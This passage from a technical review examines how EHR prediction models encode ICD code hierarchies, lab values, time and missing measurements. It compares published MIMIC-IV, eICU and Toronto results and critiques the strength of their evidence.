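GRAM predates the large models that developers now pretrain on patient records and adapt to many tasks. In *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hierarchy still helps such models. They pretrained on diagnoses from all hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, not only intensive care, and added the ICD-10 hierarchy in two ways.

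The token version builds on BEHRT, a transformer that represents each diagnosis as a sum of vectors for the code, the patient's age and the position in the record. Thukral and colleagues added up to three more vectors to this sum, for the code's first one, two and three characters (S, S7 and S72 for S72.001A). In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden codes.

The graph version starts from a network of codes in which an edge joins two codes that occur together more often than chance would predict. The strength of the edge between codes a and b is based on

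log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the share of visits with both codes. To this network the researchers added edges from each code to its chapter, its block and a group of all codes with the same first two characters. A graph neural network learns vectors that predict which nodes have an edge between them, and a transformer uses these vectors as its starting embeddings.

Each of the three levels can be on or off, which gives seven versions with some hierarchy and one without. Thukral and colleagues compared each of the seven with the version without hierarchy, using both methods on two tasks. The tasks were to predict readmission within 30 days and whether the next admission would be an emergency. AUROC was higher with the hierarchy in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. The two exceptions were the token method with only the middle level,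 once on each task.

| Task | Method | AUROC without hierarchy | Highest AUROC with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, MIMIC-IV | Token | 0.681 | 0.692 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-IV | Graph | 0.699 | 0.711 |
| Emergency admission, MIMIC-IV | Token | 0.768 | 0.794 |
| Emergency admission, MIMIC-IV | Graph | 0.750 | 0.758 |
| Return to ICU, eICU | Token | 0.565 | 0.571 |
| Return to ICU, eICU | Graph | 0.565 | 0.587 |

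Most of these gains are about 0.01, and the table slightly overstates them by showing the best of seven versions. The count of 26 out of 28 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each group of seven comparisons shares one baseline, so a single unlucky training run for the baseline would make all seven look good. The significance test doesn't address this because it accounts for chance only in the choice of test patients, not in training. Results were less consistent for the other score, F1, which combines precision and sensitivity at one threshold. With all three levels, the token version had its highest AUROC for readmission, but its F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.573.

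For the transfer test, the researchers kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only a new final classifier on eICU patients. They also changed the task to predicting whether a patient would return to intensive care during the same hospital stay. This tests whether the representation of diagnoses learned in Boston is useful elsewhere, but it isn't external validation as defined earlier, because the classifier was trained on labels from eICU patients.

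Six of the seven graph versions with a hierarchy did significantly better than the graph baseline. The one with all three levels did best, but its AUROC of 0.587 is not far above guessing. The token version improved only with its coarsest level, from 0.565 to 0.571. In Boston, its finest level had given the study's largest gain, from 0.768 to 0.794 for emergency admissions, but it made no difference in eICU. This may be because hospitals agree more on a patient's broad group than on the exact code, or because the task changed.

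The two methods are hard to compare by level name because each defines the levels differently. The token version's finest level is the category S72, which the graph version doesn't have. The graph version's finest level is S7, the token version's middle level. For the hip fracture, the graph's middle and finest levels contain the same codes, S70 to S79, so some of the graph versions differ less than their labels suggest.

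Grouping codes by their first two characters raised AUROC in eICU from 0.565 to 0.583 in the graph version, but left it at 0.564 in the token version. The method of adding a hierarchy therefore seems to matter, as well as the level. Thukral and colleagues suggest that the graph did better because patterns of codes occurring together are more stable across hospitals. But the graph baseline also had those patterns and scored no better than the token baseline. A more likely reason is that training on the hierarchy's edges pulls a code's own vector towards those of related codes, while the token version leaves a noisy vector in place and adds a group vector to it.

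### What averaging over ancestors leaves out

SMI, the method from Song and colleagues that the previous section introduced, needs no training. It takes a language model's embeddings of the text descriptions at five levels of the hierarchy, from the broadest category down to the code itself, and adds them up. Their main theorem is about noise. If level ℓ has weight w_ℓ and its concept occurs n_ℓ times, and the weights add up to 1, the noise in the result is proportional to

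Σ w_ℓ²/n_ℓ

compared with 1/n for the code alone. For a code that occurs 10 times, with ancestors that occur 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times, equal weights make the noise variance about 22 times smaller.

The theorem does not account for the bias described earlier, because it assumes the true distance between two codes stays fixed, while averaging shrinks it. With equal weights, averaging keeps only a fifth of the difference between a code and its parent. Song and colleagues give severity and complications as examples of such differences. A classifier can learn to magnify the remaining difference, but doing so also magnifies the noise in it.

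There is no gain for two codes with the same parent. They share four of their five levels, which cancel when we subtract one average from the other, leaving a fifth of the difference between the codes' own embeddings. Signal and noise are both divided by five, so their ratio doesn't change. The theorem's formula gives an improvement for such pairs only because it treats the noise in their shared ancestors as independent. SMI could therefore help a model distinguish a rare kidney disease from a rare lung disease, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to help with mild and severe forms of the same disease.

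SMI also uses the same weights for every code, although a code's own data should get more weight when more patients have that code. A second version uses validation data to choose a weight for each level, but it still applies those weights to all codes.

The results on MIMIC-IV fit this account fairly well. AUROC for mortality was 0.861 with the language model's ordinary embeddings, 0.874 with SMI and 0.880 with the version that selects its weights. The standard errors were about 0.01. The paper defines mortality in one place as death within 90 days of discharge and in another as death during the next hospital stay. The gain was larger for 98 rarely prescribed drugs. The share of these in the model's top 15 suggestions rose from 37.6% to 41.4% with SMI and 44.2% with selected weights.

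Song and colleagues compared the ten eICU hospitals with the most patients. They modeled the distribution of patient embeddings at one hospital and measured how much less likely another hospital's embeddings were under that model. The average gap was 50.8 with SMI and 74.1 with the ordinary embeddings. They didn't predict any outcomes in eICU, and a smaller gap doesn't show that predictions improve. They also reduced the diagnoses to 72 three-digit codes, which left out the finest level, where the theorem's guarantee is strongest.

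### Using the hierarchy to save labels

A hierarchy can also shape a model that doesn't use diagnosis codes to make predictions. In *OC-Distill*, Liang, Jo and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of vital signs and similar measurements in MIMIC-III. They used diagnoses only in pretraining, to decide which patients should have similar embeddings.

Their starting point is contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of one patient's data and trains the model to give them similar embeddings, while pushing the embeddings of all other patients away. This pushes apart two patients with kidney stones as hard as a patient with kidney stones and one with a head injury. Liang and colleagues therefore reduce the push between patients with related diagnoses. For two codes, they define

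similarity = (number of shared nodes) / (number of nodes on either path)

where a path runs from just below the root of the ICD tree to the code. If each path has four nodes and the first three are the same, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. For patients with several diagnoses, they match each code with the most similar code of the other patient and average the results. The push between two patients then has weight (1 − similarity)⁵, which is about 0.01 in this example.

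To see how many labels the method saves, they froze the pretrained model and trained a simple classifier on a small share of the 16,861 training stays. They compared the method with ordinary contrastive learning and with a version that counts only identical codes as similar.

| Labelled data | Ordinary contrastive learning | Identical codes only | ICD hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.673 |
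| 5% | 0.723 | 0.731 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.728 | 0.741 | 0.757 |
| 100%, whole model retrained | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.789 |

With 5% of the labels, the hierarchy gave a higher AUROC than either alternative did with 10%. With all the labels and the whole model retrained, the advantage nearly disappeared, and matching identical codes had a slightly higher AUPRC (0.387 against 0.379). The full method, which also uses clinical notes during training, reached an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.788 for a transformer without any of this pretraining.

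Pretraining reduces only the number of outcome labels needed, because it still requires patients' diagnosis codes. This helps a hospital that has many coded stays but few labels for a new outcome. A second hospital with different coding habits could also run the model, since it needs only measurements as input. But the first hospital's coding habits would still have influenced which patients the model treats as similar, and Liang and colleagues mention missing codes and upcoding (recording a more serious diagnosis than the patient has) as weaknesses.

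### Hierarchies against a plain transformer

In each of these studies, the researchers chose the baselines for their own new method. Chen and colleagues used several older hierarchy methods as baselines for a different method, so they had less reason to favour the older ones. These included GRAM, HAP, which represents a code using information from the whole hierarchy and not only its ancestors, and G-BERT, which combines a graph of the hierarchy with a pretrained transformer. The task was to predict the groups of diagnoses at the next visit.

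| Model | Hierarchy | AUPRC on MIMIC-III (%) | AUPRC on MIMIC-IV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 29.83 | 29.25 |
| RETAIN (recurrent network) | No | 27.92 | 28.22 |
| GRAM | Yes | 27.24 | 30.57 |
| HAP | Yes | 27.82 | 31.75 |
| G-BERT | Yes | 29.10 | 32.95 |

All three hierarchy methods scored below the plain transformer on MIMIC-III and 1.3 to 3.7 points above it on MIMIC-IV. G-BERT's shortfall on MIMIC-III is about the size of the variation between training runs.

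The error formula suggests the opposite. Borrowing from related codes should have helped more in MIMIC-III, which had 7,023 patients and about 58 occurrences per code on average, than in MIMIC-IV, which had 94,402 patients and about 640 occurrences per code.

GRAM also scored below RETAIN on MIMIC-III and above it on MIMIC-IV. Both use recurrent networks, so a difference in architecture doesn't explain the reversal, though it might explain why GRAM scored below a transformer. A better explanation may be that these methods have to learn how much to borrow. GRAM has to learn vectors for all the ancestors and a network to set the weights, and with few patients the error in learning these could outweigh the noise that borrowing removes. The formula assumed that the parent's risk was known almost exactly and that the weight didn't have to be learned. The two datasets also use different codes,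 ICD-9 in MIMIC-III and ICD-10 in MIMIC-IV, so dataset size may not be the reason for the reversal.

On MIMIC-IV, HAP beat the transformer on both common and rare diagnoses, by 2.7 points for those with more than 500 occurrences and by 1.1 points for those with fewer than five. Relative to the transformer's score, the gain was larger for the rare diagnoses, at 19% compared with 8%.

A hierarchy may not help even when there is more data. In Song and colleagues' tests, also on MIMIC-IV, GRAM had a lower AUPRC than BEHRT, which has no hierarchy, for mortality, readmission and drug recommendation. The tasks and set-up differed from Chen and colleagues', and the ranking of methods may change from one study to another.

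Chen and colleagues also tested GraphCare, RAM-EHR and KARE, three systems that add knowledge graphs or retrieved medical text. All three beat the transformer on both datasets, scoring 31.2% to 32.4% on MIMIC-III and 31.5% to 33.1% on MIMIC-IV. But G-BERT, which uses only the hierarchy, outscored two of them on MIMIC-IV, so the extra relations seem to add less when there are more patients to learn from.

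### Where hierarchies break

ICD groups diseases mainly by body system or cause, but the risk of death often depends on severity. In ICD-10, sepsis due to staphylococcus (A41.2) is in the chapter on infections, while septic shock (R57.2) is in the chapter on symptoms and abnormal findings. Liang and colleagues' formula would give these two codes a similarity of 0, although one patient could easily have both. It would give A41.2 a higher similarity to a stomach infection, which is in the same chapter but usually much less dangerous. A flexible model trained on enough patients can learn that septic shock is what matters, but a hierarchy slows this down by treating the wrong codes as similar.

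Hospitals also differ in whether they record such codes at all. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared codes for severe sepsis with a review of patients' charts. The share of true cases that had the code ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another. A hierarchy can't recover a diagnosis that nobody entered, though it can correct for differences in detail. If one hospital names the exact bacterium and another writes "unspecified", both codes have the same parent.

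Payment affects coding as well. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence that awareness of sepsis and financial incentives lead staff to diagnose and code it more diligently. Antonios (2016), in *Impact of documentation on interpretation of administrative data*, describes programmes at US hospitals that improved documentation, mainly for financial reasons. Expected mortality rose because the records listed more complications, but observed mortality stayed the same. A model that relied on those codes would have predicted more deaths among patients who were no sicker than before. Retraining would lower the risk attached to the codes, and in a method like GRAM it would also lower the risk attached to rare related codes whose use hadn't changed.

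The hierarchy can also change. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, and many codes have no simple equivalent. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* sorts the old codes into those with an identical new code, those that split, those that merged, those with no counterpart, and "convoluted" cases where several codes map to each other in both directions. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes one set of Illinois billing data in which 36% of the mappings were convoluted. It also reports sudden changes in how often some diseases appeared in Medicare records after the switch, ranging from a fall of 8.9% for irregular heartbeat to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses. For the ICD-9 codes in MIMIC, *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* found one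 matching ICD-10 code in 10,741 cases and several possible matches in 5,297. Thukral and colleagues had to convert the older MIMIC-IV codes before training, so the place of some diagnoses in their hierarchy depended on how they chose among such matches.

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, measured how much the switch can harm a model that doesn't convert the codes. They trained a recurrent network on Boston patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis, using inputs similar to those of a commercial system. Its AUROC fell from 0.729 on patients from those years to 0.525, barely better than guessing, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Without the inputs that relied on ICD codes, it fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. Networks trained and tested on all years together did almost as well without the codes (0.783) as with them (0.787).

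A hierarchy that covers both ICD revisions should reduce this problem, because the old and new codes for a disease can share a parent. Chen and colleagues found some support for this when they trained GraphCare, RAM-EHR and KARE on the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV and tested them on the ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III, using text descriptions to connect the two. AUPRC was 2.5 to 3 points lower than with training on MIMIC-III directly. The loss was modest, but it put all three models slightly below the plain transformer trained on MIMIC-III. Both databases also come from the same hospital, so the test does not show how well the models transfer between hospitals.

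The same approach can help a model work in another country. *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification* applied a US model for detecting a rare heart disease to German records. Of 946 German codes, 721 had an exact US match and another 119 matched on the first three characters. The researchers assigned the other 106 by hand. Where codes didn't match fully, they used the closest related code higher in the hierarchy, which left 870 distinct codes. The model could then run on German data, though some detail was lost.

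Another weakness of knowledge graphs is that a relation can be true in textbooks but hard to find in a hospital's records. In *Robustly Extracting Medical Knowledge from EHRs*, Chen, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) tried to learn which diseases cause which symptoms from 273,174 emergency visits in Boston, and compared the result with a graph that physicians had put together for Google. Their best model assumed that each disease a patient has can cause a symptom independently of the others. Its AUPRC for recovering the physicians' links was only 0.34, and it dropped to 0.20 using only patients under 21 and to 0.17 using only those aged 85 and over.

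Small samples explain part of that drop, since these were the two smallest age groups. Older patients also tend to have several diseases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a symptom. The match with the physicians' graph was especially poor for obesity, and patients with obesity had 4.3 recorded diseases on average, compared with 3.0 overall. The physicians' graph was incomplete, so some links counted as errors may have been real.

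A textbook relation between a symptom and a disease may therefore be correct even when a hospital's records don't show it. It may still add little to a model's predictions at that hospital, because staff don't record the symptom, or record it for so many other reasons that it no longer indicates the disease. The same relation could be useful at a hospital with different patients or more thorough notes.

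## How codes, values, time and missing measurements are encoded

A code hierarchy relates diagnoses to one another, but most entries in an ICU record are measurements. Before training starts, developers have to decide how to turn each measurement's code, value and time into model input, and these decisions are inductive biases too.

### One glucose result

Suppose a 62-year-old with pneumonia has a blood glucose of 175 mg/dL at 3:10 a.m., and the laboratory's normal range is 70 to 140. For logistic regression or boosted trees, developers usually summarise the day's results, for example as the latest, highest and average glucose. A transformer can take the individual result as one or more tokens.

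Most transformers for health records use a glucose value's decile instead of the exact number. Developers sort all the glucose values in the training data, divide them into ten groups of equal size, and replace each value with its group. A value of 175, for example, might become "ninth decile".

| Choice | Input for this result | Assumption at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Code and value in one token (joint) | "glucose, ninth decile" | Levels of different tests have nothing in common |
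| Code and value in two tokens (factorised) | "glucose", then "ninth decile" | A high value means something similar for every test |
| Time as patient age | Position 22,700, the patient's age in days | Days between events matter, but hours within a day don't |
| Time as interval tokens | "2 to 6 hours", then the result | The approximate gap since the last event matters |
| Order only | The next position in the sequence | Only the order of events matters |

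Joint encoding gives each combination of test and decile its own token, so 1,000 tests need 10,000 tokens. Factorised encoding uses one token for the test and a shared token for the decile, so it needs only 1,010. However, the model then has to learn from data how each test changes the meaning of the same value token. For example, a high glucose suggests diabetes or severe stress, while a high creatinine suggests failing kidneys. Joint encoding avoids this problem, but its tokens don't indicate that the ninth and tenth deciles of glucose are adjacent.

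With either encoding, the deciles depend on the training hospital's patients. At a hospital with more diabetic patients, a glucose of 175 might be in the seventh decile. If developers recalculate the deciles there, the same token will stand for different glucose levels at the two hospitals.

### Eight encodings at a children's hospital

*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these options at a children's hospital in Toronto. The study tested combinations of three choices: joint or factorised tokens, age or interval tokens for time, and whether to include workflow stages. Including workflow stages turns a laboratory test from one event, the result, into three events for the order, sample collection and result.

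This gives eight encodings. The researchers pretrained one transformer for each encoding, using the records of about two million patients. They then froze the transformers and trained logistic regressions on their output for 74 tasks, such as predicting a transfusion, an abnormal laboratory result or death in hospital. For most tasks, the models used records up to midnight on the day of admission. To test transfer, the researchers applied the frozen transformers to adults in MIMIC-IV and trained new logistic regressions for 13 of the tasks.

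| Choice | AUROC gain in Toronto | Toronto tasks improved | AUROC gain in Boston | Computation for pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tokens instead of factorised | 0.008 | 73 of 74 | 0.008 | 39.5% less |
| Age instead of interval tokens | 0.007 | 71 of 74 | 0.002 (not significant) | 9.6% less |
| Workflow stages included | 0.007 | 64 of 74 | Under 0.001 (not significant) | 35.6% more |

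Joint encoding makes records shorter, so more of each patient's history fits into the model. Guo and colleagues tested whether this explained its advantage by giving both kinds of model the same number of events, and the result did not change. With codes alone and no values, joint and factorised encoding did about equally well. Adding values raised AUROC by 0.009 with joint encoding and left it almost unchanged with factorised encoding. A transformer can in principle learn to combine a code with the value token that follows it, but 169 million events don't seem to have been enough to learn this.

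The researchers also found that, compared with encoding only the order of events, age positions raised AUROC by just 0.003 and interval tokens lowered it by 0.003. Knowing the time between events therefore helped a little, but extra tokens were a bad way to supply this information.

Joint encoding had the same advantage in Boston as in Toronto, although 69.8% of the Boston events were outside the vocabulary learned in Toronto. Numeric results must have had better coverage than other events, because more than 85% of codes without a value and of events with a text result were outside that vocabulary. Ten of the 13 Boston tasks were to predict abnormal laboratory results, which may also have favoured an encoding that makes better use of values.

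Testing fewer tasks in Boston probably does not fully explain why the gain from age positions was smaller there. All three choices should have about the same margin of error in this design, roughly 0.003 in Boston, so a gain of 0.007 would have been clear. Guo and colleagues suggest that positions calibrated to children's ages become unreliable for adults.

The result for workflow stages is harder to interpret because MIMIC-IV doesn't record them. Pretraining on Toronto's workflow stages didn't help on MIMIC-IV, but the test didn't cover hospitals that record the same stages and work differently, where the learned patterns could help or mislead a model.

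Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer test can't separate the effects of vocabulary, patients and institution. The median age, for example, was 7 in Toronto and 54 in Boston. They also pretrained at only one hospital and tested only frozen models. Another weakness is that they pretrained each encoding only once. Their margins of error reflect differences between tasks, not between training runs, and a lucky run could improve many tasks at once.

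The best Toronto model had a mean AUROC of 0.815 in Boston, compared with 0.842 for the best model pretrained in Boston. This gap of 0.027 is over three times the gain from joint encoding.

### Bins, raw numbers and normal ranges

In *Representation Before Training*, Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested joint encoding on adults, with six training runs for each encoding. They pretrained 156 transformers on MIMIC-IV and used the first 24 hours of each hospital stay to predict outcomes in the next 24. They sorted the outcomes into eight families, four yes-or-no and four numeric.

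With deciles, joint encoding did better on average in all eight families, with statistically significant gains in six. The largest gains were in predicting future measurements. For the lowest heart rate, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks rose from 0.445 to 0.694. In the family that included death, AUROC rose by only 0.004, so the choice of encoding may matter less for predicting death than for predicting the next day's vital signs.

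Lee and colleagues also tried building in medical knowledge by replacing deciles with separate groups of bins below, within and above each laboratory test's normal range. This didn't improve predictions consistently, and neither did using up to 100 equal-sized bins. The models may have learned some of this knowledge from the data. With 100 bins, a simple classifier correctly identified from a bin's embedding whether the bin was inside the normal range 93% to 97% of the time, although nobody had given the model the ranges. With 10 or 20 bins, the classifier did no better than always choosing the more common answer.

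Another method, xVal, avoids bins by multiplying one shared embedding by the standardised value. It lowered AUROC by 0.050 to 0.057 in the yes-or-no families, and the cause is unclear. One possible cause is that multiplication moves low and high values in opposite directions from the middle, which is a poor starting point when both are dangerous. But later layers can correct for this, and adding a learned offset didn't help.

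### Codes the model has never seen

When a model has a fixed vocabulary, an event without a token has no embedding, so developers usually drop it, however important it is. In the Boston data, 69.8% of events were outside Toronto's vocabulary, even though the researchers had already mapped both hospitals' records to OMOP, a common standard for health data. Hospitals that share a standard list of concepts can still use different parts of it.

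A narrower standard can increase the overlap by leaving more out. Dozens of clinician-scientists designed one for intensive care, the Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit Data Format (CLIF), and chose which events to keep. When Lee and colleagues converted MIMIC-IV to CLIF, the vocabulary shrank from 17,752 tokens to 397. Predictions improved for four families of outcomes and got worse for two. AUROC rose by 0.032 for abnormal vital signs but fell by 0.050 for starting dialysis. The experts' selection seems to have removed a lot of noise along with some useful signals, and a model can't learn from events that the standard omits. Lee and colleagues tested CLIF only in Boston, so they didn't measure whether it helps models work across hospitals, which is its main purpose.

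*Bridging the EHR Divide* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence that mapping codes can work between countries. Zhang pretrained transformers on insurance records of almost four million people in Taiwan, converted the Boston records in MIMIC-IV to the Taiwanese vocabulary, and then trained the models further on them. For death within 90 days, AUPRC was 0.503 without pretraining, 0.569 with pretraining in Taiwan and 0.593 with pretraining in Boston. Pretraining in Taiwan therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that pretraining in Boston did. For readmission, the three results differed by at most 0.008.

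Developers can also replace the fixed vocabulary with text, as Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) did at the Toronto hospital in *PORTER*. For the glucose result, their model, PORTER, passes a short description such as "Measurement: Glucose" to BioLORD, a language model trained on biomedical names and definitions. BioLORD stays frozen, so an event from any hospital gets an embedding if it has a readable name.

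PORTER handles the value separately. If the laboratory supplies a normal range, it calculates

r = (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

and limits the result to between −2 and 3. For a glucose of 175 and a range of 70 to 140, r is 1.5. If there is no range, PORTER uses a logarithm of the value. A small network turns this number into two vectors, γ and β, which adjust the embedding of the description:

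input = (1 + γ) ⊙ embedding + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors element by element. This encoding replaces the training hospital's deciles with a medical prior, the normal range. The prior can also vary between hospitals, so the same glucose would give an r of 2.6 at a laboratory with an upper limit of 110.

The researchers compared PORTER with an otherwise nearly identical model that used a fixed vocabulary of joint tokens. They tested both models in Toronto and on 36 tasks in Boston. They also renamed every event for the same Toronto patients, using the hospital's own terms instead of OMOP's. The two sets of descriptions shared only two entries.

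| Model | Toronto | Toronto, renamed events | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | 0.884 | Can't run | 0.810 |
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER, random embeddings for names | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| PORTER, values written as text | 0.880 | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| PORTER, no values | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.804 |
| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained on the records in that column | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.848 |

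Renaming the events lowered PORTER's AUROC by 0.036, to 0.848, although the patients and their outcomes were the same. The paper describes the new score as 97.1% of the AUROC of a model trained on the new names. Counting only the AUROC above 0.5, the level of guessing, gives 93%.

In Boston, PORTER did better than the fixed-vocabulary model on 31 of the 36 tasks and closed about a third of the gap between that model and one pretrained on Boston records. Results from reduced versions of PORTER suggest that this improvement required both meaningful names and good handling of values. PORTER's AUROC was about the same as the fixed-vocabulary model's with random embeddings, and lower with meaningful names but no values, or with values written as text.

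Handling values separately, instead of writing them as text, added 0.004 in Toronto but 0.022 in Boston. This may be because normal ranges, unlike bare numbers, give a value a similar meaning at both hospitals. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from normal ranges, but they trained and tested at the same hospital, where the model could learn the local scale from data. The ranges could still help when a model is used at a different hospital. The PORTER experiments can't confirm this because they didn't isolate the effect of the ranges from the rest of the method.

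### Pooling hospitals that use different codes and languages

Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, compared text with codes and with variables matched by hand. They used seven datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria, and predicted outcomes such as death and kidney injury from the first 12 hours in intensive care. A language model translated Dutch and German words into English. The table shows the mean AUROC for models trained on each dataset separately and for one model trained on all seven.

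| Model | Input | Separate training | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAIB | 48 measurements matched by hand | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| Rajkomar | All events, as codes | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| GenHPF | All events, as translated text | 0.767 | 0.785 |
| ReMed | Translated text, including events before intensive care | 0.776 | 0.788 |

The Rajkomar and GenHPF models have similar structures and use the same events, so they give the fairest comparison of codes and text. They did equally well with separate training. Pooling slightly lowered the code model's AUROC and raised the text model's by 0.018. When two hospitals use different codes for glucose, a code model has to learn about each code separately, while a text model can combine what it learns from both hospitals.

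ReMed trained on pooled data had an average AUROC 0.008 higher than separately trained YAIB. But the difference ranged from zero to 0.013 across the seven datasets, and ReMed's results varied by about 0.01 between runs. ReMed could also use a patient's earlier history, which YAIB couldn't.

These pooled results don't count as external validation, because every dataset contributed training patients. Hur and colleagues came closer to testing a new hospital when they trained on one dataset and then adapted the model using 10% of the training data from another. ReMed and YAIB then did about equally well on average. Using text avoided the need to match variables by hand, but it didn't clearly improve predictions at the new site.

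### Letting old measurements fade

If nobody measures the patient's glucose again after 3:10 a.m., a model that requires hourly values has to fill the gap. Carrying the last reading of 175 forward assumes that the patient's glucose hasn't changed, while filling in the average for all patients discards that reading.

An early compromise was GRU-D, by Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*. GRU-D is a recurrent network, which goes through a record step by step and keeps a memory of what came before. Its designers assumed that a measurement becomes less relevant with time and that an unmeasured value tends to return to a default level, as they explained in the 2016 preprint. GRU-D therefore fills a gap with

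x̂ = γx′ + (1 − γ)x̄, with γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

Here x′ is the last measured value, x̄ is the average in the training data, and δ is the time since the last measurement. Training fits w and b separately for each test, so an old glucose value can lose influence faster than an old body weight. If the last glucose value was 175, the average is 130, w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0, the estimate falls to 167 after 2 hours, 144 after 12 hours and 134 after 24.

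GRU-D also multiplies its memory by a similar decay factor, and at each step it receives a 0 or 1 for each test to show whether staff measured it. The decay is a soft constraint because training can set w close to zero or make the model rely on these markers instead.

The time-aware LSTM, which Baytas and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the inputs alone and discounts only the memory. It was designed for records with long gaps between visits. A learned layer splits the memory C into a short-term part, S = tanh(WC + b), and the remainder. The network then keeps the remainder and shrinks the short-term part:

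C* = (C − S) + S · g(Δt), for example with g(Δt) = 1/log(e + Δt)

Here Δt is the time since the previous visit. If it is measured in days, the short-term part keeps 76% of its strength after one day and 29% after 30 days. The model learns what belongs in the short-term part during training, but the designer chooses the curve g.

Decay towards the average suits a temporary disturbance, such as a rise in glucose after a meal, better than a lasting abnormality. In a patient with chronic kidney failure, creatinine stays high whether or not anyone measures it, but GRU-D uses the same decay rate for this patient's creatinine as for everyone else's. The average also comes from the training hospital, so if a second hospital treats sicker patients, GRU-D will pull their missing values towards a level that is too healthy.

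### When the timing of a test reflects worry or routine

The decay formula depends on the time since a test, but not on why staff haven't repeated it. They may have stopped testing glucose because the patient was stable, was in surgery, or had moved to comfort care. GRU-D fills in the same value in all three cases. Its memory and markers might help it distinguish them, but only through patterns in how the training hospital works.

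Selective testing also distorts the average. Suppose one patient has a glucose of 200 and gets 24 tests a day, while another has a glucose of 110 and gets two. The average across the two patients is 155, but the average of the recorded values is 193. GRU-D's estimates would drift towards 193 for both patients.

Researchers made a related mistake with real glucose data when they attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients to the body clock. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes later work which found that at least part of the rhythm came from more frequent testing of sicker patients. The review also explains that staff usually collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A test at another time often means that someone is worried. In some cases, the time of day a doctor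 ordered a test predicted death better than its result did.

The amount of testing can also indicate how sick a patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) found the same pattern in 297,861 participants in a US research programme. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing for 32.1% of those who later developed functional impairment and 51.4% of those who didn't.

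The same imbalance can affect pretraining. Developers often join all patients' records into one long stream and train on random stretches of it, so patients with longer records count for more. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues, 2026) gave patients more equal weight and kept the model from mixing information between neighbouring records. AUPRC rose by 2.7% relative to the usual method on four MIMIC-IV tasks. Average results also improved on eICU and Korean data, where the researchers trained new models instead of transferring the MIMIC-IV models.

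A model can use the pattern of missing measurements as an input. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) compares several ways to do this, including counting the tests, adding markers for missing values and the time since the last test, and using GRU-D. All of these can make a model depend on local testing habits.

Adding the timing and frequency of measurements to Pike's models helped in Boston but not clearly in eICU, which shows how much hospitals vary. The Boston-trained model with these inputs had a lower error than the one without them in 48% of eICU hospitals. When Pike weighted hospitals equally, the extra inputs made predictions slightly but significantly worse.

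Pike also simulated hospitals that measure less often. Models trained and tested within eICU did benefit from inputs describing the timing and frequency of measurements. But when Pike randomly removed half the measurements from the test records, the benefit disappeared, and with only a quarter left, these inputs increased the error. Retraining on records with equally few measurements restored the benefit, so the inputs were still useful, but what they indicated had changed. The retrained models did worse on complete records, so retraining this way wouldn't produce one model that suits every hospital.

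In another experiment, Pike combined the predictions of the Boston models with and without timing and frequency inputs, using eICU patients to set the weights. The model with these inputs received a weight of 0.50 for complete records, 0.26 with half the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter. A hospital with some outcome data of its own could use this method to decide how much to rely on inputs that reflect testing habits.

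### Specialised time models against plain ones

Researchers have since proposed many models more complex than GRU-D for handling irregular measurements. Some use differential equations to describe how a patient's state changes between tests. Recent comparisons suggest that much of this complexity is unnecessary.

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2025), in *Still Competitive*, returned to a recurrent network with exponential decay. Unlike GRU-D, their model doesn't fill in missing values, because errors in those estimates can build up over time. Its memory simply decays between measurements and updates when a new one arrives. When predicting the next measurement or event, it matched or outperformed newer transformers, graph networks and differential-equation models on several datasets. These tasks differ from predicting death, but they should favour models that represent time well.

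Transformers don't seem to need elaborate encodings of time either. In *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025) removed the time information from a transformer's inputs or replaced it with more complex versions. Lee and colleagues report that neither change made a statistically significant difference on four MIMIC-IV tasks. In their own tests, order alone did slightly better than interval tokens in all eight families, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

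The order of measurements can carry much of the information about their timing because staff measure unstable patients more often. Ten glucose results in a row suggest close monitoring even without their times. A model that uses only the order can therefore still depend on a hospital's testing habits.

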